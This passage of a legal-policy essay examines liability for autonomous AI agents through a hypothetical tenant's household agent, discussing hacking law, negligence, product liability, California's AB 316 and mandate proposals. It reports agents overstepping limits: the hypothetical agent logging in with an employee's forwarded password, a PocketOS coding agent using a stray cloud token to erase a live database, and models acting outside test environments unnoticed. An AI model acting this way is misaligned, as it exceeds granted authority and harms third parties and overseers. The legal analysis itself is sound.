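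A buyer can get a remedy without proving fraud. A jug described as watertight must be watertight, whatever the seller believed, and UK rules on misleading commercial practices can apply even if nobody intended to mislead. In the United States, the FTC can show that a business practice was deceptive without proving intent. It is already investigating OpenAI and other AI companies.

### Recklessness in place of intent

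One proposal is to let prosecutors in hacking cases prove recklessness instead of intention. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and unreasonably takes it, without wanting the harm. The CFAA already punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Applying the recklessness standard to the access itself would fit the Hugging Face incident much better than requiring intention does. A court could then consider what OpenAI saw in May, how it responded and whether continuing was reasonable.

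Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking (葉, 2026, in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

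"Should have known" is negligence, a lower standard than recklessness because it covers people who never thought about the risk. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and many criminal lawyers would object to imprisoning people for carelessness about a computer. Almost any strong model can now hack, so in practice a developer's guilt would depend on what counts as a reasonable precaution. Bailey objects that hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and doubts that amending the CFAA would help.

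None of this would make Maya a criminal, since she didn't know of any risk that her agent would use stolen passwords. That seems right for a tenant, but it means nobody is criminally liable for act (d) unless the company had been warned.

Congress has not settled on an approach. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats want new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing law.

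### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to commit crimes unknowingly. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a shelf, and a young child gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as the killer, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do a criminal act. In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed applying the doctrine to AI systems.

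It works well for a thief who tells an agent to get into other people's accounts and lets it choose which ones. The thief intended the break-ins, and the fact that the agent chose the details is no more a defence than the child's part was for the mother. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 addresses the same kind of case. Nair reports that it directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

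But the doctrine holds a guilty person responsible for a crime carried out through an innocent intermediary, so it applies only when there is a guilty person. In *R v Michael*, that was the mother. Maya wanted her household to run smoothly and OpenAI wanted test results, so neither had the criminal intention the doctrine requires.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which have none. They propose that the law treat a program as something that acts for people and creates risks for others, and hold it to objective standards instead of looking for an intention in the software. In practice, this means holding the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program to those standards.

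They describe two ways of doing this, both familiar from other areas of law. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can drop the intent requirement and apply either a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care, or strict liability, under which having taken care is no defence. Ohm similarly suggested to the Senate that strict liability apply in the gravest cases, where an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

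The proposal resembles Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine*, in which he considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In the lettings portal example, a court could consider whether a careful person given Maya's instruction would have used an employee's password. A careful person would not have done so, so the agent's act fell below the standard. The court could then examine whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as blocking any login that the user hadn't supplied for that purpose.

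Presuming intention is the more troubling version for criminal law. A hacking conviction implies that someone broke in deliberately, and courts in both countries are reluctant to convict people of serious offences without proof of a guilty mind. Imposing a civil penalty on the company for inadequate safeguards would be fairer than pretending that it meant to enter the portal.

An objective standard can also prohibit too much. If the law presumed that pricing software intended the foreseeable effect of its behaviour, two agents that only watched each other's prices might be guilty of collusion, though two shopkeepers who did the same would not be. A legislator could avoid this by regulating something narrower than the price, such as whether a business's agent may exchange messages with its competitors' agents. Maya's agent could then keep checking what Tom charges for a mug, but its maker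 would have to stop it from discussing the price with Tom's agent.

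## Who is responsible when the agent chose the act

British and American regulators agree that a company can't escape responsibility for an AI agent by saying the agent acted on its own. The ICO took that position in early October, and later that month it joined the other three UK regulators in a common statement. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each regulator is already doing about them. On 16 November, eight days before Muse reached the UK, the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what it expects of firms that bring these products to market. Neither the statement nor the letter can change the law, so each regulator still depends on the rules it already enforces.

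Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. A shop that buys an agent to handle refunds should check how the supplier trained it and have someone with suitable experience review its decisions regularly. If the agent ignores the shop's extended returns period, the shop should correct it quickly. A shop that breaks consumer law may be fined and have to compensate its customers.

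This guidance is for businesses, so it doesn't make Maya responsible for her agent. Consumer law binds the company that sold her the agent, but mainly for her benefit. Maya's landlord, who never dealt with that company, would need another legal basis for a claim.

Enforcement is also at an early stage. In October, Neely pointed out in *AI agents* (2026) that the ICO had not found any of the developers it questioned in breach.

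In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the lower fare within 90 days, although another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected that argument because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The passenger still had to prove negligence, and succeeded because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

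A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 on Google's AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected Google's defence that users can check the summaries themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In both cases a company had published false information on its own website. Maya's agent used an employee's password to change a record in a lettings firm's portal, so it is much less clear whose act the change was.

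### An employee or a tool

The CMA can compare an agent to an employee because consumer law puts duties directly on the business, whoever carries them out. In other areas of law, employers are usually responsible for an employee's wrong through vicarious liability, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. The employee must have committed the wrong in the course of employment, and English courts look for a close connection between the wrong and the job.

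In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, against his employer's printed orders. The employer had to pay because the driver had done it while doing his job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues on the internet. The UK Supreme Court held that the employer was not vicariously liable because the auditor had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

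Suppose Maya employed a human housekeeper who used the forwarded password to get the boiler repaired sooner. The housekeeper would be doing Maya's work by improper means, which is closer to the bus driver's case than the auditor's, so Maya would probably have to pay for any damage. But vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's wrong, and software isn't a person. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and so can't be liable. If the agent commits no wrong in law, Maya can't be vicariously liable for what it did, so this doctrine leaves her better off using an agent than employing a housekeeper.

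Even if Parliament extended vicarious liability to software, courts would struggle to distinguish an agent doing its job badly from one acting for its own reasons. Employees sometimes act for reasons that come from their private lives, but nearly everything an agent does results from its instructions, its training or something it has read.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson compares agents to tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he criticised human-sounding language about agents as a way for companies to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. He argued that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would wonder what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents.

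Ferguson's comparison of AI agents to tools assumes that somebody told the tool what to do. A drill may be faulty, but its user chooses where to drill. The DRCF's foresight paper describes agentic AI as "a shift from AI as a tool", so regulators who agree on the result don't all compare agents to tools.

Agents can also stray far from the task they were given. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting, and with that token it erased the volume where the live database was stored. This is very similar to what Maya's agent did with the forwarded password.

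Under the tool argument, some person or company is responsible, but it could be either whoever gave the tool its task or whoever made it. In 2024, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general tool stretched the agency's powers, and the FTC cancelled the order after he became chair. That reasoning wouldn't protect the company behind Maya's agent, because Maya didn't misuse it.

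Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. It reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation may clarify what the FTC expects of developers, but a landlord who lost money because of a tenant's agent would still have to sue someone to recover it.

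### The landlord's £2,000

Suppose Maya's landlord, Helen, owns several flats that the same lettings firm manages. Because the repair record falsely lists Maya's boiler as "urgent", the firm's plumber goes there first. A leak in another of Helen's flats goes unrepaired for two days and brings down a ceiling, which costs Helen £2,000 to repair.

Helen's easiest claim is against the lettings firm for breach of contract, and it doesn't depend on AI being involved. Her contract requires the firm to manage her flats with reasonable care, and the firm emailed an employee's password to a tenant. She could sue the firm and leave it to recover a share from anyone else who was legally responsible. If the firm has gone out of business, she will have to consider claims against Maya, the company that provides the agent, and the developer of the underlying AI model.

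### What Helen would have to prove in negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI and civil liability this summer. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out its view of how the law deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this means the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the statement doesn't bind courts, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

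The law firm Mills & Reeve expects negligence to remain the main route where no contract applies. Helen would have to prove that the defendant:

- owed her a duty of care
- failed to take reasonable care
- caused the damage by that failure
- could have foreseen damage of that kind

The collapsed ceiling strengthens her negligence claim, because English courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physically damaging other people's property. If the delay had only cost her £2,000 in rent, without damaging the flat, she would usually have no claim in negligence.

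Helen would struggle to prove that Maya was careless. Maya gave the agent a broad instruction and access to her inbox, as its maker intended. A reasonable tenant wouldn't expect the agent to log in as an employee of the lettings firm. That would change if the agent had previously told Maya that it had used other people's passwords. Muting the notifications would protect Maya less here than under the hacking offences, because negligence depends on what a careful user would have noticed.

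An article in Lawfare argues that discussions of AI liability too often overlook users. If a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing how often it goes wrong, the developer should not bear all the blame. Liability can also deter users who know that a product is dangerous. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't apply to Maya until she has some warning.

The provider is a better target. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce considers that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. Here the provider decided what the agent could do with a password it found. Helen would argue that a careful provider would have blocked any login that the user hadn't supplied for the purpose. The provider could hardly claim that nobody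 knew of the risk after the PocketOS incident and the 44 real cases of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues collected.

Helen doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw exactly how the password would lead to the ceiling damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Falsely marking one repair as urgent predictably delays others, some of which will be for leaks.

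The provider would probably blame the lettings firm for sending out the password. A court could treat both as causes of the damage, since the password did no harm until the agent used it. Helen could then recover the full £2,000 from the provider, which could claim part of it back from the firm.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle for her than the law. A £2,000 dispute belongs on the small claims track in England, where the winner usually can't recover lawyers' fees and can recover at most £750 for an expert. Finding out why an agent chose a particular login would probably cost much more than £750, and the provider holds the logs.

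Her claim against the model's developer is weaker. *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A developer that knows its models pick up stray passwords can foresee this sort of harm, even if it has never heard of the lettings portal. But it can reply that it warned the provider, and that the provider chose the agent's tools and access and decided when it asks the user. The distinction between developer and provider matters less if one company makes both the model and the agent, as Google does with Gemini Spark.

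### Liability for a defective product

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, expressly including software, whether or not they were at fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so an agent that Maya is already using would normally come under the previous directive, from 1985.

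Suppose Maya and Helen live in Dublin and the agent is new enough. Helen would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects it.

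A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a connected service that it still controls. An agent that runs on its provider's servers remains under the provider's control for as long as a customer uses it, so the provider couldn't escape liability by arguing that the defect only appeared months after the customer signed up.

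The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. If Helen presents a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the agent was defective if the provider fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if Helen shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The provider can rebut these presumptions, but they may help a person with a £2,000 claim against the company that has all the logs more than not having to prove fault.

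However, the directive covers only unsafe products, and the provider might argue that an agent that uses the wrong login is unreliable but not unsafe. The ceiling weakens that argument, though a court might consider it very different from a repair record.

Helen's claim could also fail because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. She lets the flat for money but her tenant lives in it, so courts will have to decide whether that use is exclusively professional. A corporate landlord couldn't claim at all, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so Maya couldn't use it to recover the cost of the blinds or the energy contract's exit fee.

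The model's developer may be liable together with the provider, because the directive covers components. Helen would have to show that the model was defective and made the agent defective. A free, open-source model developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds one into an agent it sells is still liable for the agent.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence therefore remains mostly a matter of national law.

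The UK still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether software alone qualifies. The Act wouldn't help Helen anyway, because it covers damage to property only if the owner intended the property mainly for private use, and she bought the flat to let.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design.

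### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has turned the regulators' position into a rule for private lawsuits. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. According to Yao, the law rules out autonomy as a standalone defence but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the design of the system.

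AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If Helen sued in Sacramento, she would have to prove negligence or a defective product. The defendant could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame others, such as the lettings firm.

The foreseeability argument could undo much of what the law achieves. A provider can't argue that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and the same evidence may support both arguments. Yao notes that some scholars would have courts ask whether the type of failure was foreseeable, rather than the particular failure. Without an approach like that, a provider might benefit from selling a less predictable agent.

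AB 316 is also less helpful when several agents contribute to one result. Suppose Maya's agent had asked the lettings firm's own agent to raise the priority of her repair, and the firm's agent had agreed. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that legislators choose between three rules for such cases:

- each developer is liable for the whole loss
- each pays in proportion to its fault
- a court presumes that the developer of the agent coordinating the work is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise

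The first rule would suit Helen best, because she could recover her whole loss from one company and leave that company to pursue the others. Dividing the loss by fault might be fairer to the developers, but she would have to find and sue all of them. Srinivasan also wants a log of every handoff between agents and identity standards that connect each agent to its developer. Without those, Helen might not discover that a second agent was involved.

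### A "reasonable agent"

Courts applying these rules will need some idea of what a careful developer does. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk act and gets the user's confirmation first. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have significant financial or legal consequences.
- The agent shows how certain it is and where its information comes from when users may rely on its advice.
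- The agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- The company keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, permissions and approvals.

Yao finds that, for long-running agents, a single permissions prompt at set-up "does little work once the agent has begun acting over time". Maya's case supports this. She gave the agent access to her inbox months before the password arrived there, so she could not have considered that risk when she agreed.

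Yao would have a court decide liability for a harmful step by checking whether the user set an overall goal, whether the log connects that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether it took a high-risk step without confirmation. Maya's agent was pursuing her goal of a working household, but by means she hadn't authorised. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client chooses the result but not the methods and so is generally not liable for the methods. Yao would instead hold liable the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom.

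If the agent had replaced Maya's goal with one of its own, Yao would apply the rule on a "frolic", which is an employee's departure from the job for private purposes. An employer isn't vicariously liable for a frolic, so Maya would again avoid liability. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

Helen would therefore prefer the agent to have been on a frolic, because then she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But an agent told to keep a household running can connect almost anything to that goal, including the blinds. The vaguer the instruction, the harder it is to show that the agent abandoned it. A developer could then face a lighter form of liability for an agent with very broad instructions than for one with a narrow task, which seems the wrong way round.

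The contractor comparison is also incomplete. When a human contractor floods a neighbour's flat, the neighbour can sue the contractor. An agent can't pay, so Yao would have the neighbour sue the company behind it instead. That may be good policy, but it goes further than the rule on contractors.

Yao's proposal on logs would help Helen more directly, because it would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logs and can't produce a reliable record. Ferguson has similarly argued that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies must, in practice, record who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. If Helen's provider couldn't show which login the agent had used and why, she might win without an expert.

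Requiring confirmation is less certain to work. Yao accepts that users may get used to the prompts, and the Claude Code figures suggest that many already have. The content of the prompt matters too. Maya would probably have approved "Mark boiler repair as urgent?" without thinking about it, but she might have stopped at a prompt that named the employee whose login the agent was about to use.

A user can switch off some of these checks. Yao would assign more of the fault to a user who made an informed choice to use autonomous mode, but would not excuse a developer whose agent then did something with serious legal consequences that the user was never warned about. The CMA also expects suppliers to make it easy for consumers to control an agent while using it.

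### When everyone has been careful

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses the harder question of who bears the loss when an agent departs from its instructions "despite safeguards" and can't itself be held accountable. The paper draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry, according to PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* (2026). It covers only civil liability and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026). Access Partnership, a consultancy, describes it as an audit of where private law works, where it is under strain and where it is likely to fail.

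Suppose the provider had blocked stray passwords in every way its engineers could think of, and the agent still got into the portal by a route nobody anticipated. If Maya, the provider and the model's developer had all taken reasonable care, Helen couldn't recover from any of them in negligence. She might have a product liability claim in Dublin, but in England she would probably have to bear the loss if the lettings firm couldn't pay.

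Lawyers disagree about whether the law has a gap here. Rossini (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026) also wants changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. By contrast, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, 2026) support a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre arguing that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Herbosch (*Liability for AI Agents*, 2025) finds that AI fits traditional liability law better than people usually assume. The Taskforce thinks English law can resolve most disputes without special legislation.

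Both sides can be right, because an agent's autonomy doesn't stop Helen from suing a person or company, but she may lose against each of them. The law also leaves some other accidental losses with the victim. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), a lorry crashed into a shop because its driver had a medical condition he didn't know about. The shop's owners recovered nothing because the driver had not been negligent.

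Unlike that driver, an agent's provider can measure how often its agents overstep and include the cost in its price. If one agent in 10,000 caused a £2,000 loss each year, a provider with a million users would owe £200,000, or 20p per user. That is a strong argument for making providers strictly liable for physical damage of this kind, with a right to recover part of the money from users who ignored clear warnings. The argument is weaker for a model's developer that never sees the agent's permissions or logs, unless the same fault appears in several companies' agents.

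Strict liability wouldn't help a victim who can't find anyone to sue, for instance when an unknown person has left an open-source agent running on a rented server. Yao accepts that compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund would sometimes serve victims better, such as when the liable party can't pay. In the UK, motor insurers already pay for such a fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, but nobody has to insure a personal AI agent.

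## Proposals to define delegated authority in law

Maya's one sentence about her household has had to serve as a grant of authority, a consent and a spending policy. Several proposals would replace it with a mandate, a recorded grant of authority that states what an agent may do, within which limits and for how long. Maya would still not have to ask for each task, but she would make some choices beforehand, in a form that a shop, bank or court could check. Google's payment mandates already do this for purchases, and the FCA plans a framework covering delegated authority in finance. A general statute could extend the idea to contracts, messages and logins.

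A full mandate would have five parts, though few proposals include all of them.

| Part | Problem it addresses | Example for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether an act was within the agent's authority | Pay bills, switch energy tariffs, order cleaning products, book a cleaner |
| Limits | A spending cap that doesn't restrict what the agent buys | £40 an order; no exit fees; no details about other people; only logins that Maya supplied |
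| End date | Permission that outlasts the user's attention, or her life | Three months after she signs |
| Revocation | Companies that don't know the authority has ended | One button that also notifies every company the agent deals with |
| Log | Disputes about what the agent did and why | Each act, with the part of the mandate that allowed it |

Even if Maya died and nobody told the agent, the end date would require it to stop renewing her contracts within three months.

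### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed a federal law along these lines, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, short for the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. He published a discussion draft in June (Warner, 2026) and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

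The draft's stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft's access rules as portability and interoperability requirements for agents. The draft includes rules on authority largely because a platform that has to admit outside agents needs to know whom they act for.

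The draft applies to a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would qualify, but a lettings portal or a cleaning firm would not. Even if Maya lived in Sacramento, most of the businesses her agent dealt with would have no duties under the draft.

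An agent's provider is anyone who operates or offers it, including a user who runs it only for herself. A hobbyist with an open-source household agent would therefore have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface for agents, though the FTC could let providers register by self-attestation. By contrast, the EU's AI Act places no deployer's duties on private users.

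**User authorisation.** Section 3 gives every user of a large platform the right to appoint an agent to manage interactions, purchases, content and account settings "on the same terms as a user". Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) gives online banking and travel booking as examples in its summary of the draft. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the FTC would have to make rules that let platforms verify an agent's request for access and let users easily revoke their permission. The rules would also have to include a way to tell the platform promptly about a revocation.

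A platform could refuse an agent if the agent's provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent. The platform could also set reasonable security standards, but it would have to report each refusal based on those standards to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Several of the largest American banks have more than 50 million customers, so they would find it hard to keep blocking all outside agents.

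The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill, as introduced, would have agents enter a platform through a separate "door" and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. Perplexity's Comet assistant works roughly that way, so the bill wouldn't fully resolve disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

The draft requires a limited scope but doesn't define what counts as limited, and it doesn't require an end date. A provider might argue that "keep my household running" is limited enough because it excludes Maya's job. The FTC could prevent this, since the draft lets it set uniform terms for agents and specify the authorised scope in settings where privacy, money or safety is at risk.

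**Duties.** Under section 3(g), an agent must:

- safeguard the data it handles, use them only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never use them for advertising or profiling
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing the user foreseeable harm
- act consistently with the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take
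- keep real-time records of its actions
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission

Neither terms of service nor the user's consent can waive these duties. The phrase "reasonable expectations" is close to the test in agency law, so the draft allows an agent to infer goals within reason, though Maya's blinds would probably fail that test.

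The rule on data could also protect her housemate, Dan. The draft defines user data as information linked to "a specific person", who need not be the user. If the agent found Dan's hospital appointment in an online calendar, it could share only the details the cleaning service reasonably required, so it could not mention the hospital.

The rule against self-dealing is less carefully written. Read literally, it forbids an agent to benefit itself, but a program has no bank account, and the 10% commission on the blinds went to the agent's maker. The FTC would probably interpret the rule to cover the maker. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals" because their influence on an agent lasts and the user can't see it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lee wants to reshape duties such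 as loyalty to account for shadow principals.

Under the draft, the user can ask to see the agent's records, except any she has told the agent to delete. That exception protects her privacy but could harm other people. Maya's landlord, Helen, would have no right to see which login the agent had used, and Maya could have had the agent delete the record before Helen complained.

**Standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have 180 days to identify open protocols for agents or, if none exist, publish model standards. For delegation, these would cover:

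- credentials that carry a limited, revocable authority
- checks on an agent's identity and registration
- revocation that takes effect in real time
- records that others can audit

These standards might change how the law treats Maya's energy contract more than the duties would. If the agent presented a credential that ruled out exit fees, the energy company could hardly rely on apparent authority to enforce one. A broad credential, however, would make it harder for Maya to get out of the contract. Companies outside the draft's definition of a large platform could also adopt the standards voluntarily.

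The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't determine when an agent legally binds its user, or who pays if an authenticated agent acts without authority. For example, an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" might choose one that costs far more than the user expected. The bill would set up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" by agents. The group wouldn't have to consider harm to consumers.

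The FTC would enforce the Act and, when setting a fine, would count each affected user as a separate violation. But an agent's breaches would count against its provider only if they formed a "pattern or practice". One unwanted set of blinds wouldn't be enough, but the same mistake in thousands of homes probably would be. The provider would also have a separate duty to maintain reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no new right to sue.

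### Singapore's framework and the UK's cyber clause

Singapore has published guidance instead of proposing a statute. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which later issued the discussion paper on legal responsibility, launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, so it would apply more readily to Maya's employer than to Maya.

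It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users use agents responsibly. Its advice on identity and permissions comes closest to a mandate. An agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Users shouldn't be able to give it more authority than they have, and the organisation should record what they delegate.

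The framework also recommends human approval at checkpoints, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data. Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, can also trigger a checkpoint. That would suit the office agent that started ranking job applicants, because the organisation could notice that the agent had left its usual tasks without having foreseen recruitment. It would work less well in a household, where an agent has no normal work to depart from.

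The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law. But in a negligence claim, a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation does.

The UK government is seeking powers to deal with agents that have escaped human authority. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agents and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

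The government tabled an amendment to that bill a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The new clause covers loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, but leaves both terms to be defined in later regulations.

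In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world and give it very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The geographical reach is easy to defend, since British households and companies use agents from Meta, Google and other American firms. The objection to broad discretion is stronger, at least until companies know what would count as losing oversight or control.

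How the regulations define loss of oversight and loss of control could matter a great deal. If a person loses oversight whenever nobody is watching the agent, Maya loses it every night. She never lost control if that means being unable to stop the agent, because she could have cancelled its access at any time. OpenAI's staff had clearly lost oversight, since they didn't know for several days what their models were doing at Hugging Face. Whether they had also lost control depends on whether a person controls an agent they could switch off but don't know they need to. The regulations will presumably set a threshold well above a boiler repair, but they will still have to choose between these meanings.

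### Maya's four acts under a narrow mandate

Suppose that Maya had signed the mandate in the table at the start of this section, and that software outside the model enforced it. It would have prevented all four acts in their original form:

- (a) The energy contract had an exit fee, so the agent would have had to find another tariff or ask her.
- (b) The agent could have told the cleaning firm when the flat would be empty, but not about Dan's appointment.
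- (c) All three purchases cost more than £40.
- (d) Maya hadn't supplied the lettings employee's password.

The first result depends on whether the agent can find the exit fee. According to The Regulatory Review, Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues that EU disclosure rules are based on the assumption that a person will evaluate product information, and he urges policymakers to design consumer law for both people and machines. Maya's limit would be simple to enforce if energy companies had to publish exit fees in a standard format, but if the fee is in paragraph 14 of a PDF, the limit works only if the agent reads it correctly.

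The mandate's ban on exit fees could also have cost her money. The fixed tariff saved £15 a month, so the ban would have cost her £180 if she had stayed in the flat for a year and found no equally cheap tariff without an exit fee. If she had moved out after three months, the ban would have saved her £30, after counting the exit fee. She may not have known how long she would stay when she signed the mandate.

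She would lose more from tasks she hadn't thought of. Suppose that while she is on holiday with her phone off, her oven's manufacturer recalls a part and emails her a link to book a free replacement within 14 days. An agent with the one-sentence instruction would book the visit, which she could cancel but would almost certainly want. An agent with the narrow mandate couldn't, because booking an engineer isn't on the list.

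Maya could add oven repairs to the mandate when she got home, but the next unexpected problem would be a different one. She would also have to renew the mandate every three months. As the list grew, she would be more likely to approve it without reading it, as many people already do with individual prompts.

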